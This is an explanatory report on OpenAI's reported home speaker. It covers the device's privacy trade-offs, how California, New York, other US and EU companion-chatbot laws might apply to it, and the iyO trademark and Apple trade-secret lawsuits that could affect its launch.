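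According to TechSpot, lights would reportedly come on when the speaker was listening. If the device always listens, the lights would always be on and would soon stop being informative. If they came on only during conversations, they wouldn't show the background sensing that worries critics most. People also miss indicator lights. Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues (2015) found that fewer than half of the people working at a computer noticed when its webcam light came on, and only 5% did while working on paper in front of it. Someone busy talking near the speaker might miss its lights too.

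Local processing keeps recordings away from OpenAI's staff and makes them harder for a court to obtain from the company. Other people in the house could still access them, as could a thief who gets past the device's security. A software update could also end local processing, as happened with the Echo.

Deletion has the most exceptions. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but it can keep data longer for security or legal reasons. It may even keep a copy of a temporary chat, ChatGPT's closest equivalent to a guest mode, for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. Maya's friend would have no delete button. She could ask Maya to delete the conversation or write to OpenAI herself, but only if she knew the speaker had recorded her.

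## Would the law treat it as a speaker or as a companion?

Since late 2025, several American states have regulated how chatbots behave towards people who may come to see them as companions. California exempts ordinary smart speakers from its rules, so OpenAI's duties there would depend on whether the device counts as one. If the reports are accurate, it would probably count as a companion in California, though perhaps not in New York.

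No court can rule on the device yet, so any answer rests on the wording of the laws and on press descriptions.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Meeting those needs includes showing humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions.

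A company offering a companion chatbot has to tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, publish the details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It also has to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From 1 July 2027, it must report to the state every year on its protocols and how many crisis referrals it has made.

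When the company knows that a user is under 18, the law also requires it to tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and damages equal to their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

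### The exemption for speakers

The State Assembly narrowed the bill and added exemptions for certain products before passing it, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025). A speaker must meet five conditions to be exempt.

| Condition | Best argument that the device meets it | Best argument that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It is a stand-alone consumer device | People would buy it as a separate object for the home | It would probably need OpenAI's servers to hold a conversation |
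| It functions as a speaker and voice command interface | It would play music and control appliances on request | It would also have a camera and moving parts, and OpenAI staff reportedly call it a computer |
| It acts as a voice-activated virtual assistant | People would mostly speak to it to get something done | It would sometimes talk when nobody had spoken to it |
| It does not sustain a relationship across interactions | Remembering someone's preferences is only record-keeping | It would have a personality and grow more familiar with its owner |
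| It does not generate output likely to elicit emotional responses | Recipes, timers and reminders are practical | Its movements would reportedly be meant to make it seem alive |

OpenAI should win on the first two conditions. Most smart speakers rely on a server, so if that disqualified a device, the exemption would cover hardly any of them. The third condition is harder to call, but a speaker that occasionally gives an unprompted reminder is still mainly a voice-activated assistant.

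The fourth condition is harder because the law doesn't define "relationship". A calendar stores Maya's clinic appointment, and nobody would call that a relationship. But suppose the speaker asks her that evening how the appointment went, sympathises, and brings it up again the following week. OpenAI would struggle to describe that as record-keeping, especially if it had sold the device as a companion.

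The fifth condition can't be meant literally, because an ordinary speaker that plays a sad song may well make Maya cry, and almost no speaker would be exempt. A court would probably look for something narrower, such as output that encourages feelings towards the device itself. OpenAI's speaker could fail even that test. The law describes AI as generating outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", so gestures could count as output as well as speech. Gestures might also encourage such feelings, since people who watched Apple's expressive lamp compared it to a puppy.

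A device loses the exemption if it fails either of the last two conditions, and this one seems likely to fail both. OpenAI could improve its chances of qualifying by limiting the speaker's memory to practical facts and using its moving parts only to show that it is listening or replying, but those changes would remove much of what reportedly sets it apart from an Echo.

Even without the exemption, the device would count as a companion chatbot only if it also met the law's main definition. That requirement is easier to meet, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its maker intends. The law firm ZwillGen concluded in *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025) that the definition presumably covers most general-purpose chatbots.

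OpenAI's insistence that GPT-Live is an assistant would therefore matter little. The company's estimates of attachment among ChatGPT users suggest that its models can sustain something like a relationship. OpenAI could reply that attachment doesn't prove that ChatGPT meets anybody's social needs. The trials that found no lasting benefit partly support that reply, but it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue this while selling the device as a companion.

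### ChatGPT raises the same question

The law also exempts bots "used only for" customer service, business operations, certain kinds of productivity work, internal research or technical assistance. ChatGPT does all of these things, but people also use it to talk about personal matters such as divorce. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* points out that a bot could fall within the law if its use goes beyond the listed purposes, even if most people use it for one of them.

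An analysis prepared for the California Legislature cited a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which a small subset used it as a companion. Both sides could use that finding, because it shows that companionship is a minor use of ChatGPT but also that some people use it that way, which makes it hard to meet a requirement that the product be used "only" for other purposes.

OpenAI hasn't said whether it considers ChatGPT a companion chatbot, even in its August 2026 letter to California's governor supporting a stricter law on companion chatbots. But in *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, O’Leary (2026) wrote that legislators had tried to preserve responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI would have little reason to welcome that if it thought the law didn't apply to ChatGPT.

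If ChatGPT is covered, OpenAI already needs a crisis protocol and would have to extend it to the speaker. The warning about minors has to appear in any format people use to reach the chatbot. Because the speaker has no screen, it would probably have to read the warning aloud during setup.

### Stricter rules for children in 2027

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so a speaker exempt from one law would be exempt from both.

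From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations and its push notifications by default. It must also limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory rules are somewhat looser for users aged 16 and 17. The company must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, flattering a child excessively or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

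These rules fit an app better than a speaker. The law doesn't define "push notification", so it is unclear whether the device sends one when it tells Maya's nephew, unprompted, that it is time for football practice. The law doesn't define "claim" either, so if the device hangs its head when he leaves, a court would have to decide whether a gesture can claim an emotion.

Age is a bigger problem. A company can determine each user's age, mainly from signals that phones, computers and app stores provide, or it can give everyone the protections meant for children. The signal from Maya's phone would give her age, not the age of whoever was speaking in her kitchen. If OpenAI gave everyone the children's protections, the speaker would have to forget conversations by default until the company actually knew that the person talking was an adult. The speaker could still keep the information needed to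 identify people and remember their preferences.

OpenAI could instead ban children from using the speaker, but it would still have to work out who was a child.

The new law also seems to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors without delaying the deletion, which should therefore take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't begin until July. OpenAI has told a court that its first device won't ship before the end of February. If it launched in spring, the old duties would have ended and most of the new ones wouldn't have begun. The general duty to have a suicide protocol would still apply.

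A spring launch would also avoid a child-safety risk assessment, which companies must complete from July before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. OpenAI would probably have to complete one soon afterwards, because it often replaces its models. A device already on sale would need its first independent audit by 1 January 2029.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Families can also sue over many of the rules, but only for actual harm.

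For a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the California law lets a company either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If the company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. News reports have slightly overstated the duty to notify parents. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

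### New York's narrower definition

New York's companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader because it doesn't mention memory or unprompted questions.

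OpenAI's speaker would reportedly remember its owner, and it could certainly discuss personal matters, but nobody has reported that it would ask about feelings without being prompted. "You sound upset, what happened?" would be such a question, while suggesting an early night before a meeting would not. OpenAI could probably stay outside the law by preventing the device from asking unprompted questions about feelings.

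New York also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly to improve efficiency or to help with research or technical tasks. People inside OpenAI reportedly call the device a computer for busy people, which is close to that description. Advertising it as a humanlike companion would undermine a claim to this exemption.

If the law did apply, OpenAI would need a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and would have to tell users that they aren't talking to a human. According to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026), this notice is due at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice can be spoken, which suits a device without a screen. But in a shared kitchen, a notice that Maya heard at breakfast wouldn't inform Tom, so the speaker would have to recognise each person or repeat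 the notice.

New York's law leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Unlike California's law, it doesn't give injured users a new right to sue.

### Other states and Congress

Oregon's governor signed a law on AI companions on 31 March 2026. According to BillSponsor's *Oregon Senate Bill 1546* (2026), it imposes a duty much like California's to notify users if a reasonable person would believe they were talking to a human. Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions* lists nine states that have advanced, though not necessarily enacted, bills of this kind, including Washington, Georgia and Nebraska. Arizona's legislature passed one in 2026, but the governor vetoed it, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

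Many of these bills have their own exemptions. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that in a group of similar bills, all but Georgia's excluded chatbots inside another service, which could spare companies such as Google and Meta. This exemption would probably help OpenAI less, because ChatGPT is a standalone service. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, also reported that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt key products.

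The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is the strictest of the proposed federal laws in the table. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. Its definition of an AI companion covers systems designed to encourage simulated friendship, companionship or emotional interaction, so OpenAI's intentions would matter more than they do in California.

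| Measure | Main aim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Disclosure, suicide protocols, right to sue | In force since January 2026; reporting starts in July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Protections for children | Signed September 2026; main duties start in July 2027 |
| New York companion law | Disclosure and suicide protocols | In force since November 2025 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Disclosure and other duties for AI companions | Signed March 2026 |
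| Arizona HB 2311 | Protecting minors from extreme harms | Vetoed in 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Ban on AI companions for minors | Introduced October 2025; not law by the end of August 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Child safety, privacy and parental control | Introduced June 2026; not law by the end of August 2026 |
| Kim–Husted bill | Parental safeguards; no romantic interactions with children | Introduced July 2026; not law by the end of August 2026 |

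Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes the bill that followed it. On 31 August, O'Leary still wrote of "the absence of federal action".

The federal government could also weaken the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome ones. Nelson Mullins notes that the order doesn't override state law, as an act of Congress could. The order also called for a proposal for a federal law that would override some state AI laws but leave child-safety protections in place. SB 1119 would fit that exception better than the parts of SB 243 and New York's law that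 protect adults.

The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test their chatbots, make money from them and limit harm to children. The agency uses this kind of inquiry to gather information, not to accuse anyone of breaking the law. Its similar study of social media and video companies began in December 2020 and didn't produce a report until September 2024.

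### What would apply in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has no category for companions, but three sets of its rules could apply to the speaker. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious. It would be obvious to Maya, who bought the device, but a small child might need to be told.

A ban on harmful manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also covers exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. A speaker would not break these rules just by being warm and likeable, but one that made a lonely pensioner feel guilty for going out might, if a regulator could show significant harm.

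The EU's AI Act treats emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data such as a face or voice, so detecting that someone sounds upset could count, but inferring sadness from the text of an email would not. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical and safety uses. The ban does not cover homes, where emotion recognition is generally a high-risk use subject to duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. Those duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have both backed a delay until 2 December 2027.

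### Should duties follow what a product does?

Supporters of these laws want a company's duties to depend on how its product affects people, not on what the company calls it. Otherwise, OpenAI could reduce its duties by calling its speaker a computer, and a lonely owner would be no better protected. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law from the privacy group EPIC, goes further than most state laws and would protect adults as well as children from manipulative features.

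Critics object that rules based on effects are too vague to follow. Adam Kovacevich runs Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by companies including Google. He wrote of an earlier California bill, AB 1064, that "you'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool" outside its definition, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California’s AI companion bills*. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2025, but SB 243 has a similar weakness. A company designing an ordinary speaker with a good memory can't tell from the text at what point the law would treat the speaker's memory of a user as a relationship.

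How much this matters depends on the burden on a company covered by mistake. Under SB 243 the burden is modest, since any general-purpose chatbot ought to have a suicide protocol anyway. SB 1119 adds requirements for age checks, risk assessments, audits and memory limits while relying on the same uncertain definition, so the vagueness could now do more damage. A cable industry group has urged California to adopt New York's definition, according to a California Assembly analysis of another chatbot bill. New York's definition would be clearer, but a company could escape it by removing one feature from a product that people still treated as a friend. California could do better by keeping its broad test and defining "relationship" and "emotional responses".

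The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed SB 243 on free speech grounds. It argued that requiring a protocol on suicide regulates speech by its content, so the state would have to show a compelling reason and draw the rule narrowly. The group accepted that preventing suicide is probably a compelling reason, but thought the bill didn't make clear what protocol would be enough. The enacted law specifies a crisis referral but leaves the rest of the protocol open. It also drops a ban on unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, which the group had opposed.

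Others worry that regulation could take away useful services. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *AI companions risk over regulation with state legislation* (2025) that companions can tutor students without judging them and offer support at any hour. Ambrose (2026) warned in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of laws that is costly to follow and protects children poorly. Ambrose preferred parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

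This objection is most persuasive about memory. O'Leary argues that memory lets ChatGPT continue a teenager's learning project and recognise worrying patterns over time. SB 1119 already allows a chatbot to remember what it needs to keep a child safe, which weakens the safety argument, but the limits on memory would still make learning harder. If Maya's nephew worked through fractions with the speaker on Monday evening, by default it couldn't draw on that conversation on Tuesday, and he would have to explain again where he got stuck.

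## Could lawsuits delay or change the device?

Two companies have sued OpenAI over its hardware, both in the federal court for Northern California. The audio start-up iyO sued in June 2025 over the name "io", and Apple sued in July 2026 over alleged theft of trade secrets.

OpenAI has already lost a name because of the iyO case. Apple's case could force OpenAI to redesign parts of the device or take engineers off it, but Apple did not request a sales ban in its complaint. Apple admitted in July that it didn't have the evidence it would need to win one.

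### What a plaintiff has to prove

A company suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 has to show that it owned a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened harm. To qualify as a trade secret, the information must be valuable because competitors don't know it, and the company must have taken reasonable steps to protect it.

Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, deception or persuading someone to break a confidentiality agreement. It also includes using or disclosing a secret without permission. A company may lawfully take a rival's product apart to see how it works, or arrive at the same idea independently.

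Employees can take their general skills to a new job, but not their old employer's secrets. An engineer who has tested circuit boards for eight years can use that experience at another company. If the engineer brings a confidential presentation on which machine detects which fault, the new employer could be sued. Cases are harder to decide when the engineer only remembers what the presentation contained.

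Because a trial can be years away, a plaintiff may ask for a preliminary injunction, which restrains the other side while the case is being decided. *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in the iyO case, sets out the usual test. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the injunction is in the public interest. If the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favour, the plaintiff can raise serious questions about the merits instead of showing that it is likely to win.

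Irreparable harm means harm that money can't repair. A leaked secret can't become secret again, so a court order against spreading it is fairly easy to justify. Lost sales are easier to compensate, which makes it harder to stop a rival's product before trial.

### The fight over "io"

Altman and Ive chose the name "io" in mid-2023, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's OpenAI Device Barred From Using 'io' Name* (2025). In early 2025 Jason Rugolo, the chief executive of iyO, asked Altman to fund a project on new ways of using computers, and Altman declined. OpenAI announced its purchase of io that May. iyO sued on 9 June, and 11 days later Judge Trina Thompson temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name. An appeals court upheld that order in December.

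After dropping the name "io" in February 2026, OpenAI proposed that the court either lift the temporary order or wait until 2027 to consider iyO's request for a longer one. Thompson instead granted a preliminary injunction on 23 April that bars OpenAI from using any confusingly similar name in commerce, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026).

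A company that stops doing something after a lawsuit has to make it "absolutely clear" that it won't start again, and Thompson found that OpenAI had not done so. OpenAI's main evidence was Welinder's statement that the company had decided against the name. But iyO had found eight trademark applications for similar names by an entity called Weynorth Limited. OpenAI objected to requests for documents about the applications without saying whether it had any connection to Weynorth. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI said the applications had been abandoned four days earlier, but Thompson declined to consider this because OpenAI had raised it too late.

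The injunction should have little effect on the speaker if OpenAI uses the different name it told the court it had adopted. The order does not give that name. Changing the name cost little because OpenAI had not made any packaging and the device could not ship for at least a year.

iyO could still cause more trouble. On 13 March it added trade-secret claims against the defendants and Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, according to MacTech (2026). The April injunction rests on trademark law alone, so it does not show that those claims are strong. iyO's own product is a $999 custom-fitted device for the ear, which probably has less in common with a speaker than with the earbuds OpenAI is rumoured to be developing. The case was still open in early December, with a conference due on the 17th.

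### What Apple alleges

Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), filed on 10 July, opened *Apple v. Liu* against OpenAI, io Products and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tan. Liu worked on the iPhone's electronics for eight years. Tan spent 24 years at Apple, where he rose to lead product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, and later co-founded io Products.

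Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop when he left for OpenAI in January 2026. In February, he allegedly discovered that a software bug still let him into Apple's network storage, and told a colleague still at Apple, "LOL". Apple says that over the following weeks, while developing hardware for OpenAI, he downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a presentation on how Apple makes and tests its main circuit boards.

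The allegations against Tan mostly concern recruitment. Apple says he used its internal code names to ask job candidates about unreleased products, and told current Apple employees to bring real parts to interviews for "show and tell". It also accuses him and his colleagues of giving recruits an internal Apple document on security checks for departing staff.

Of Apple's claims, those about suppliers relate most directly to a physical product. Apple alleges that OpenAI had one of Apple's partners apply a secret, multi-step metal finish after misleading the partner into thinking Apple had agreed. It also says OpenAI asked a power and battery supplier questions that only an insider would know to ask. Bloomberg later reported that the speaker would have a high-quality metal body. The finish could be connected to the speaker, but that is only an inference, because Apple did not name the speaker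 or identify the objects that the partner finished.

Apple has better evidence of what happened at Apple than at OpenAI. It quotes messages left on its laptops and cites server logs, but concedes that it has "virtually no visibility" into OpenAI and io Products. Apple expects to learn much more in discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that Apple's specific claims are unproven.

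### Hiring 400 people is not theft

Apple says more than 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford Law School professor Mark Lemley said that California allows this kind of hiring. He added that OpenAI would have a problem if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

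OpenAI has already won a similar case in the same court. Elon Musk's company xAI accused it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI pointed to eight departures but no misconduct by OpenAI itself (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). She dismissed a revised version in June, ruling that asking new employees about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

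Apple's complaint is more substantial than xAI's was. It alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief personally asked for parts, and that an OpenAI employee kept downloading files after leaving Apple. If Apple proves these allegations, OpenAI can't dismiss them as ordinary recruitment.

### How OpenAI answers

OpenAI responded in July that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", as quoted by Fortune (2026). In a longer response on 3 August, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), OpenAI denied having any of Apple's secrets and said Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information.

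OpenAI also published messages in which former colleagues at Apple asked Liu for help after he left. One copied files from his iCloud account with his permission, and in March someone asked him whom to contact about part of a power design. These messages make some of his continued contact with Apple look innocent. But they don't include the "LOL" exchange, and nobody in them asks him to download dozens of files to his own computer.

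The two companies also disagree about a warning in February. Apple said in its complaint that it wrote to OpenAI with its concerns and never got a reply. OpenAI says Apple's lawyer emailed the wrong person, described a phone call that never happened and said that Apple was "resolving any issues". The emails OpenAI published support only part of this account. The lawyer did accidentally send OpenAI's general counsel a message meant for a former Apple employee, thanking him for a call. But the lawyer also mentioned a separate letter for the general counsel, and used "resolving any issues" to describe the former employee's offer to cooperate, not a settlement with OpenAI.

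In its 31 August response to Apple's request for an injunction, OpenAI argued that Apple was suing to slow down a competitor and discourage staff from leaving, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself To Blame in Trade-Secret Fight* (2026). It also argued that Apple had not protected its information well enough, which matters because poorly protected information isn't a trade secret. An attorney consulted for AppleInsider's *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026) doubted that this defence would work. The law requires reasonable precautions, and a previously unknown bug doesn't prove that Apple's were unreasonable.

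### From "highly likely" to an order?

Before asking for an injunction, Apple sent OpenAI five demands. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI agreed to stop any access to or use of Apple's confidential information, stop any disclosure of it, and preserve evidence. It did not agree to forensic inspections of devices and accounts, or to search its own systems for Apple's information. On 3 August Apple asked the court to bar OpenAI, Tan and Liu from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing the information, as Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reported.

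On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to produce some documents faster than usual and allowed Apple to question OpenAI employees, but did not grant everything Apple asked for, according to AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026). Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that he called Apple's concerns about preserving some of the evidence "well-taken".

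At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's information. He was less sure about allowing an inspection of every device and repository that held it, calling that a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that the inspection would cover only a small number of former employees, not 400, according to Claims Journal.

OpenAI then offered an undertaking not to use the disputed information while the case continued, and to collect forensic images (exact copies of everything stored) from the devices of 14 employees, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. That is about 3.5% of the 400. A company can promise not to use information while still denying that it has any, or that it is secret, though the headline of AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets*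 (2026) suggested that OpenAI had seemingly admitted having the secrets.

No written injunction had been reported by early December 2026, so the exact terms of any injunction are unknown. Davila's remark was a prediction and doesn't restrict OpenAI. If he grants Apple's main request, OpenAI will have to immediately stop any use of the disputed information. He may not accept the undertaking as a substitute, since Thompson granted iyO an injunction even though OpenAI had promised not to use "io". An injunction would also be easier to enforce, because a company that disobeys one can be held in contempt of court.

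Apple has also accused OpenAI of destroying evidence, according to a headline that appears alongside The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). If Apple proved that OpenAI had deleted electronic evidence to keep it out of the case, the judge could tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to OpenAI. That would help Apple prove what OpenAI did with the information, which is the weakest part of Apple's case.

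### OpenAI sues back

On 27 November OpenAI filed its own claims against Apple. The main one concerns a former OpenAI employee, called Employee X in the filing, whom OpenAI had accused in October of taking files. OpenAI says he left Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple. It now says he may have joined OpenAI to steal the files. It alleges that he knew details of a new device and OpenAI's plans for later ones. In October it had said that he presented its product plans to senior Apple executives.

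OpenAI has given different figures for the number of files. In October it told the court that there were over a hundred, but its counterclaims refer to "dozens" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*). The two figures may cover different sets of documents.

In its counterclaims, OpenAI also accuses Apple of trapping its staff. OpenAI says Apple encourages employees to keep work files in personal iCloud accounts and discuss work over iMessage, then uses its access to those accounts and devices to monitor people who leave. OpenAI compares Apple to the Hotel California, which guests in the song can never leave. Shultz found the general accusation plausible but was not persuaded by OpenAI's defence of Tan and Liu.

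Apple denied using the rehired employee to get OpenAI's information and called the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract" from Apple's lawsuit. It had said in October that it found no evidence to support OpenAI's account of him.

OpenAI now faces much the same difficulty as Apple. It may be able to show that an employee took files, but it can't see from outside what the other company did with them.

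### Banning information, or banning the speaker?

A court order barring OpenAI from using Apple's information would not necessarily stop it from selling a speaker. The table compares the kinds of order that could affect the device.

| Order | What the plaintiff would mainly need to show | Likely effect on the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| No use of a confusing name | Buyers would probably confuse the two companies | A different name; iyO has already won this |
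| No use or disclosure of particular secrets | OpenAI or its staff probably took them, or may misuse them | None if OpenAI isn't using them; otherwise a redesign |
| Certain engineers kept off certain work | Those people are likely to misuse what they know | Slower development |
| No sales | The product depends on a stolen secret, and selling it would do harm that money can't repair | A delay until a redesign, a settlement or a later ruling |

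Courts often grant orders that bar a company from using a rival's alleged trade secrets. In April 2026 a federal judge in California barred an AI data company from using, disclosing or destroying information it had allegedly obtained by interviewing and hiring a rival's employee, according to *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (Mealey's, 2026). OpenAI's denials make such an order easier to grant in Apple's case, because a ban on using Apple's secrets would do OpenAI little harm if it neither has nor wants them.

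An order can also restrict individuals. In 2025 Judge Lin temporarily barred a former xAI engineer from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted from his possession, as Reuters (2025) reported. Keeping Tan away from the speaker for even a few weeks could disrupt work on it, since he runs the hardware division. But federal law does not let a judge stop people from taking a job, and a judge can limit their work only with evidence that they are likely to misuse what they know.

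To stop sales, Apple would first have to identify a specific secret and show that OpenAI used it in the device or its development. Proving that Liu downloaded a file would not be enough. Apple would then have to explain why damages or a royalty could not compensate it, and why the harm to Apple outweighed the harm to OpenAI from holding back a finished product.

Some secrets would be easier to trace than others. Apple could examine the metal finish on a speaker bought in a shop, then use OpenAI's records to find out how it was made, but a testing method would leave no trace in the speaker. Suppose Apple's presentation on circuit boards saved OpenAI's engineers four months of trial and error. The finished speaker would contain nothing of Apple's, but OpenAI would have reached the market four months sooner. A judge could delay sales by about four months to remove that advantage. Apple would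 need OpenAI's internal records to prove that the engineers used the presentation and to show how much time it saved.

Apple had listed 481 alleged secrets by 1 December, according to Engadget. A long list gives Apple more chances to find one in OpenAI's product, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used any. The list may also shrink before trial. When Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber over self-driving cars in 2017, it claimed more than 100 secrets, and the judge made it cut the list to fewer than ten.

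The Waymo case is also a useful guide to what judges do before trial. The judge ordered Uber to return downloaded files and barred the engineer, who was accused of copying them, from working on a key sensor, but let Uber's self-driving programme continue. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) notes that Apple's case against Rivos, a chip start-up that hired Apple engineers, also ended in a settlement.

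Apple could also ask the International Trade Commission to keep the speaker out of the United States. The commission is a federal agency that can block imports of goods made with stolen trade secrets. In 2021 it banned some batteries made by the Korean company SK Innovation for ten years, though SK settled with its rival LG about two months later. The commission's cases usually take well over a year, so this would be a poor way to stop a launch in early 2027. There are no reports that Apple has asked for a ban.

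### Delay without a ban

Apple could still ask Davila for a sales ban if discovery turned up evidence to support one. Its August request took 72 days to reach a hearing. If OpenAI unveiled the speaker on 15 December and Apple asked for a ban that day, the same wait would put the hearing on 25 February, just before the earliest date OpenAI has said the device could ship. A request in the spring might come after people had bought the speaker.

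Even without a ban, the lawsuit could also slow OpenAI down. Engineers have to answer questions and hand over their devices for copying, which takes time they might otherwise spend finishing a product. If OpenAI's lawyers find a doubtful file or design, the company may replace a part as a precaution and then have to retest the device.

Suppliers may be a bigger risk. OpenAI alleges that Apple has discouraged them from working on OpenAI's devices, which Apple denies. According to Apple's complaint, OpenAI has turned to Foxconn, Luxshare and Goertek, all of which also work for Apple. Even without pressure from Apple, a supplier might hesitate to make a part for OpenAI if it feared breaching its agreement with a much larger customer.

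## Why does OpenAI want to sell hardware, and would people buy this?

OpenAI's leaders say they want to create a new kind of computer. Reporters and analysts think the company also wants to reach its users without going through Apple and Google. Hardware usually earns thinner profits than software, and building devices has already led to two lawsuits against OpenAI. Neither motive explains why customers would pay $300 to $400 for a speaker.

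### A computer designed for AI

After OpenAI agreed to buy io Products, Altman and Ive (2025) wrote in *A letter from Sam & Jony* that computers could now see, think and understand, but that "traditional products and interfaces" still shaped how people used them. A month later, Altman said on OpenAI's podcast that current computers "were designed for a world without AI" (Quiroz-Gutierrez). To move a dinner booking on a phone, a user has to find the right app, page and button. An AI system could do the whole job from one spoken sentence, which makes the apps and the screen less necessary.

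Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects voice to be "the interface of the future", as quoted by Fortune (2026). Most people speak faster than they type, but they also read faster than they can comfortably listen. Marc Brysbaert (2019) put the average silent reading speed in English at 238 words a minute, while an unhurried speaker talks at about 150. A 300-word recipe takes two minutes to hear and about 75 seconds to read, and a reader can skip to the oven temperature. In October 2026, according to MacRumors, OpenAI added charts, forms and buttons to ChatGPT's answers, none of which a screenless speaker could show.

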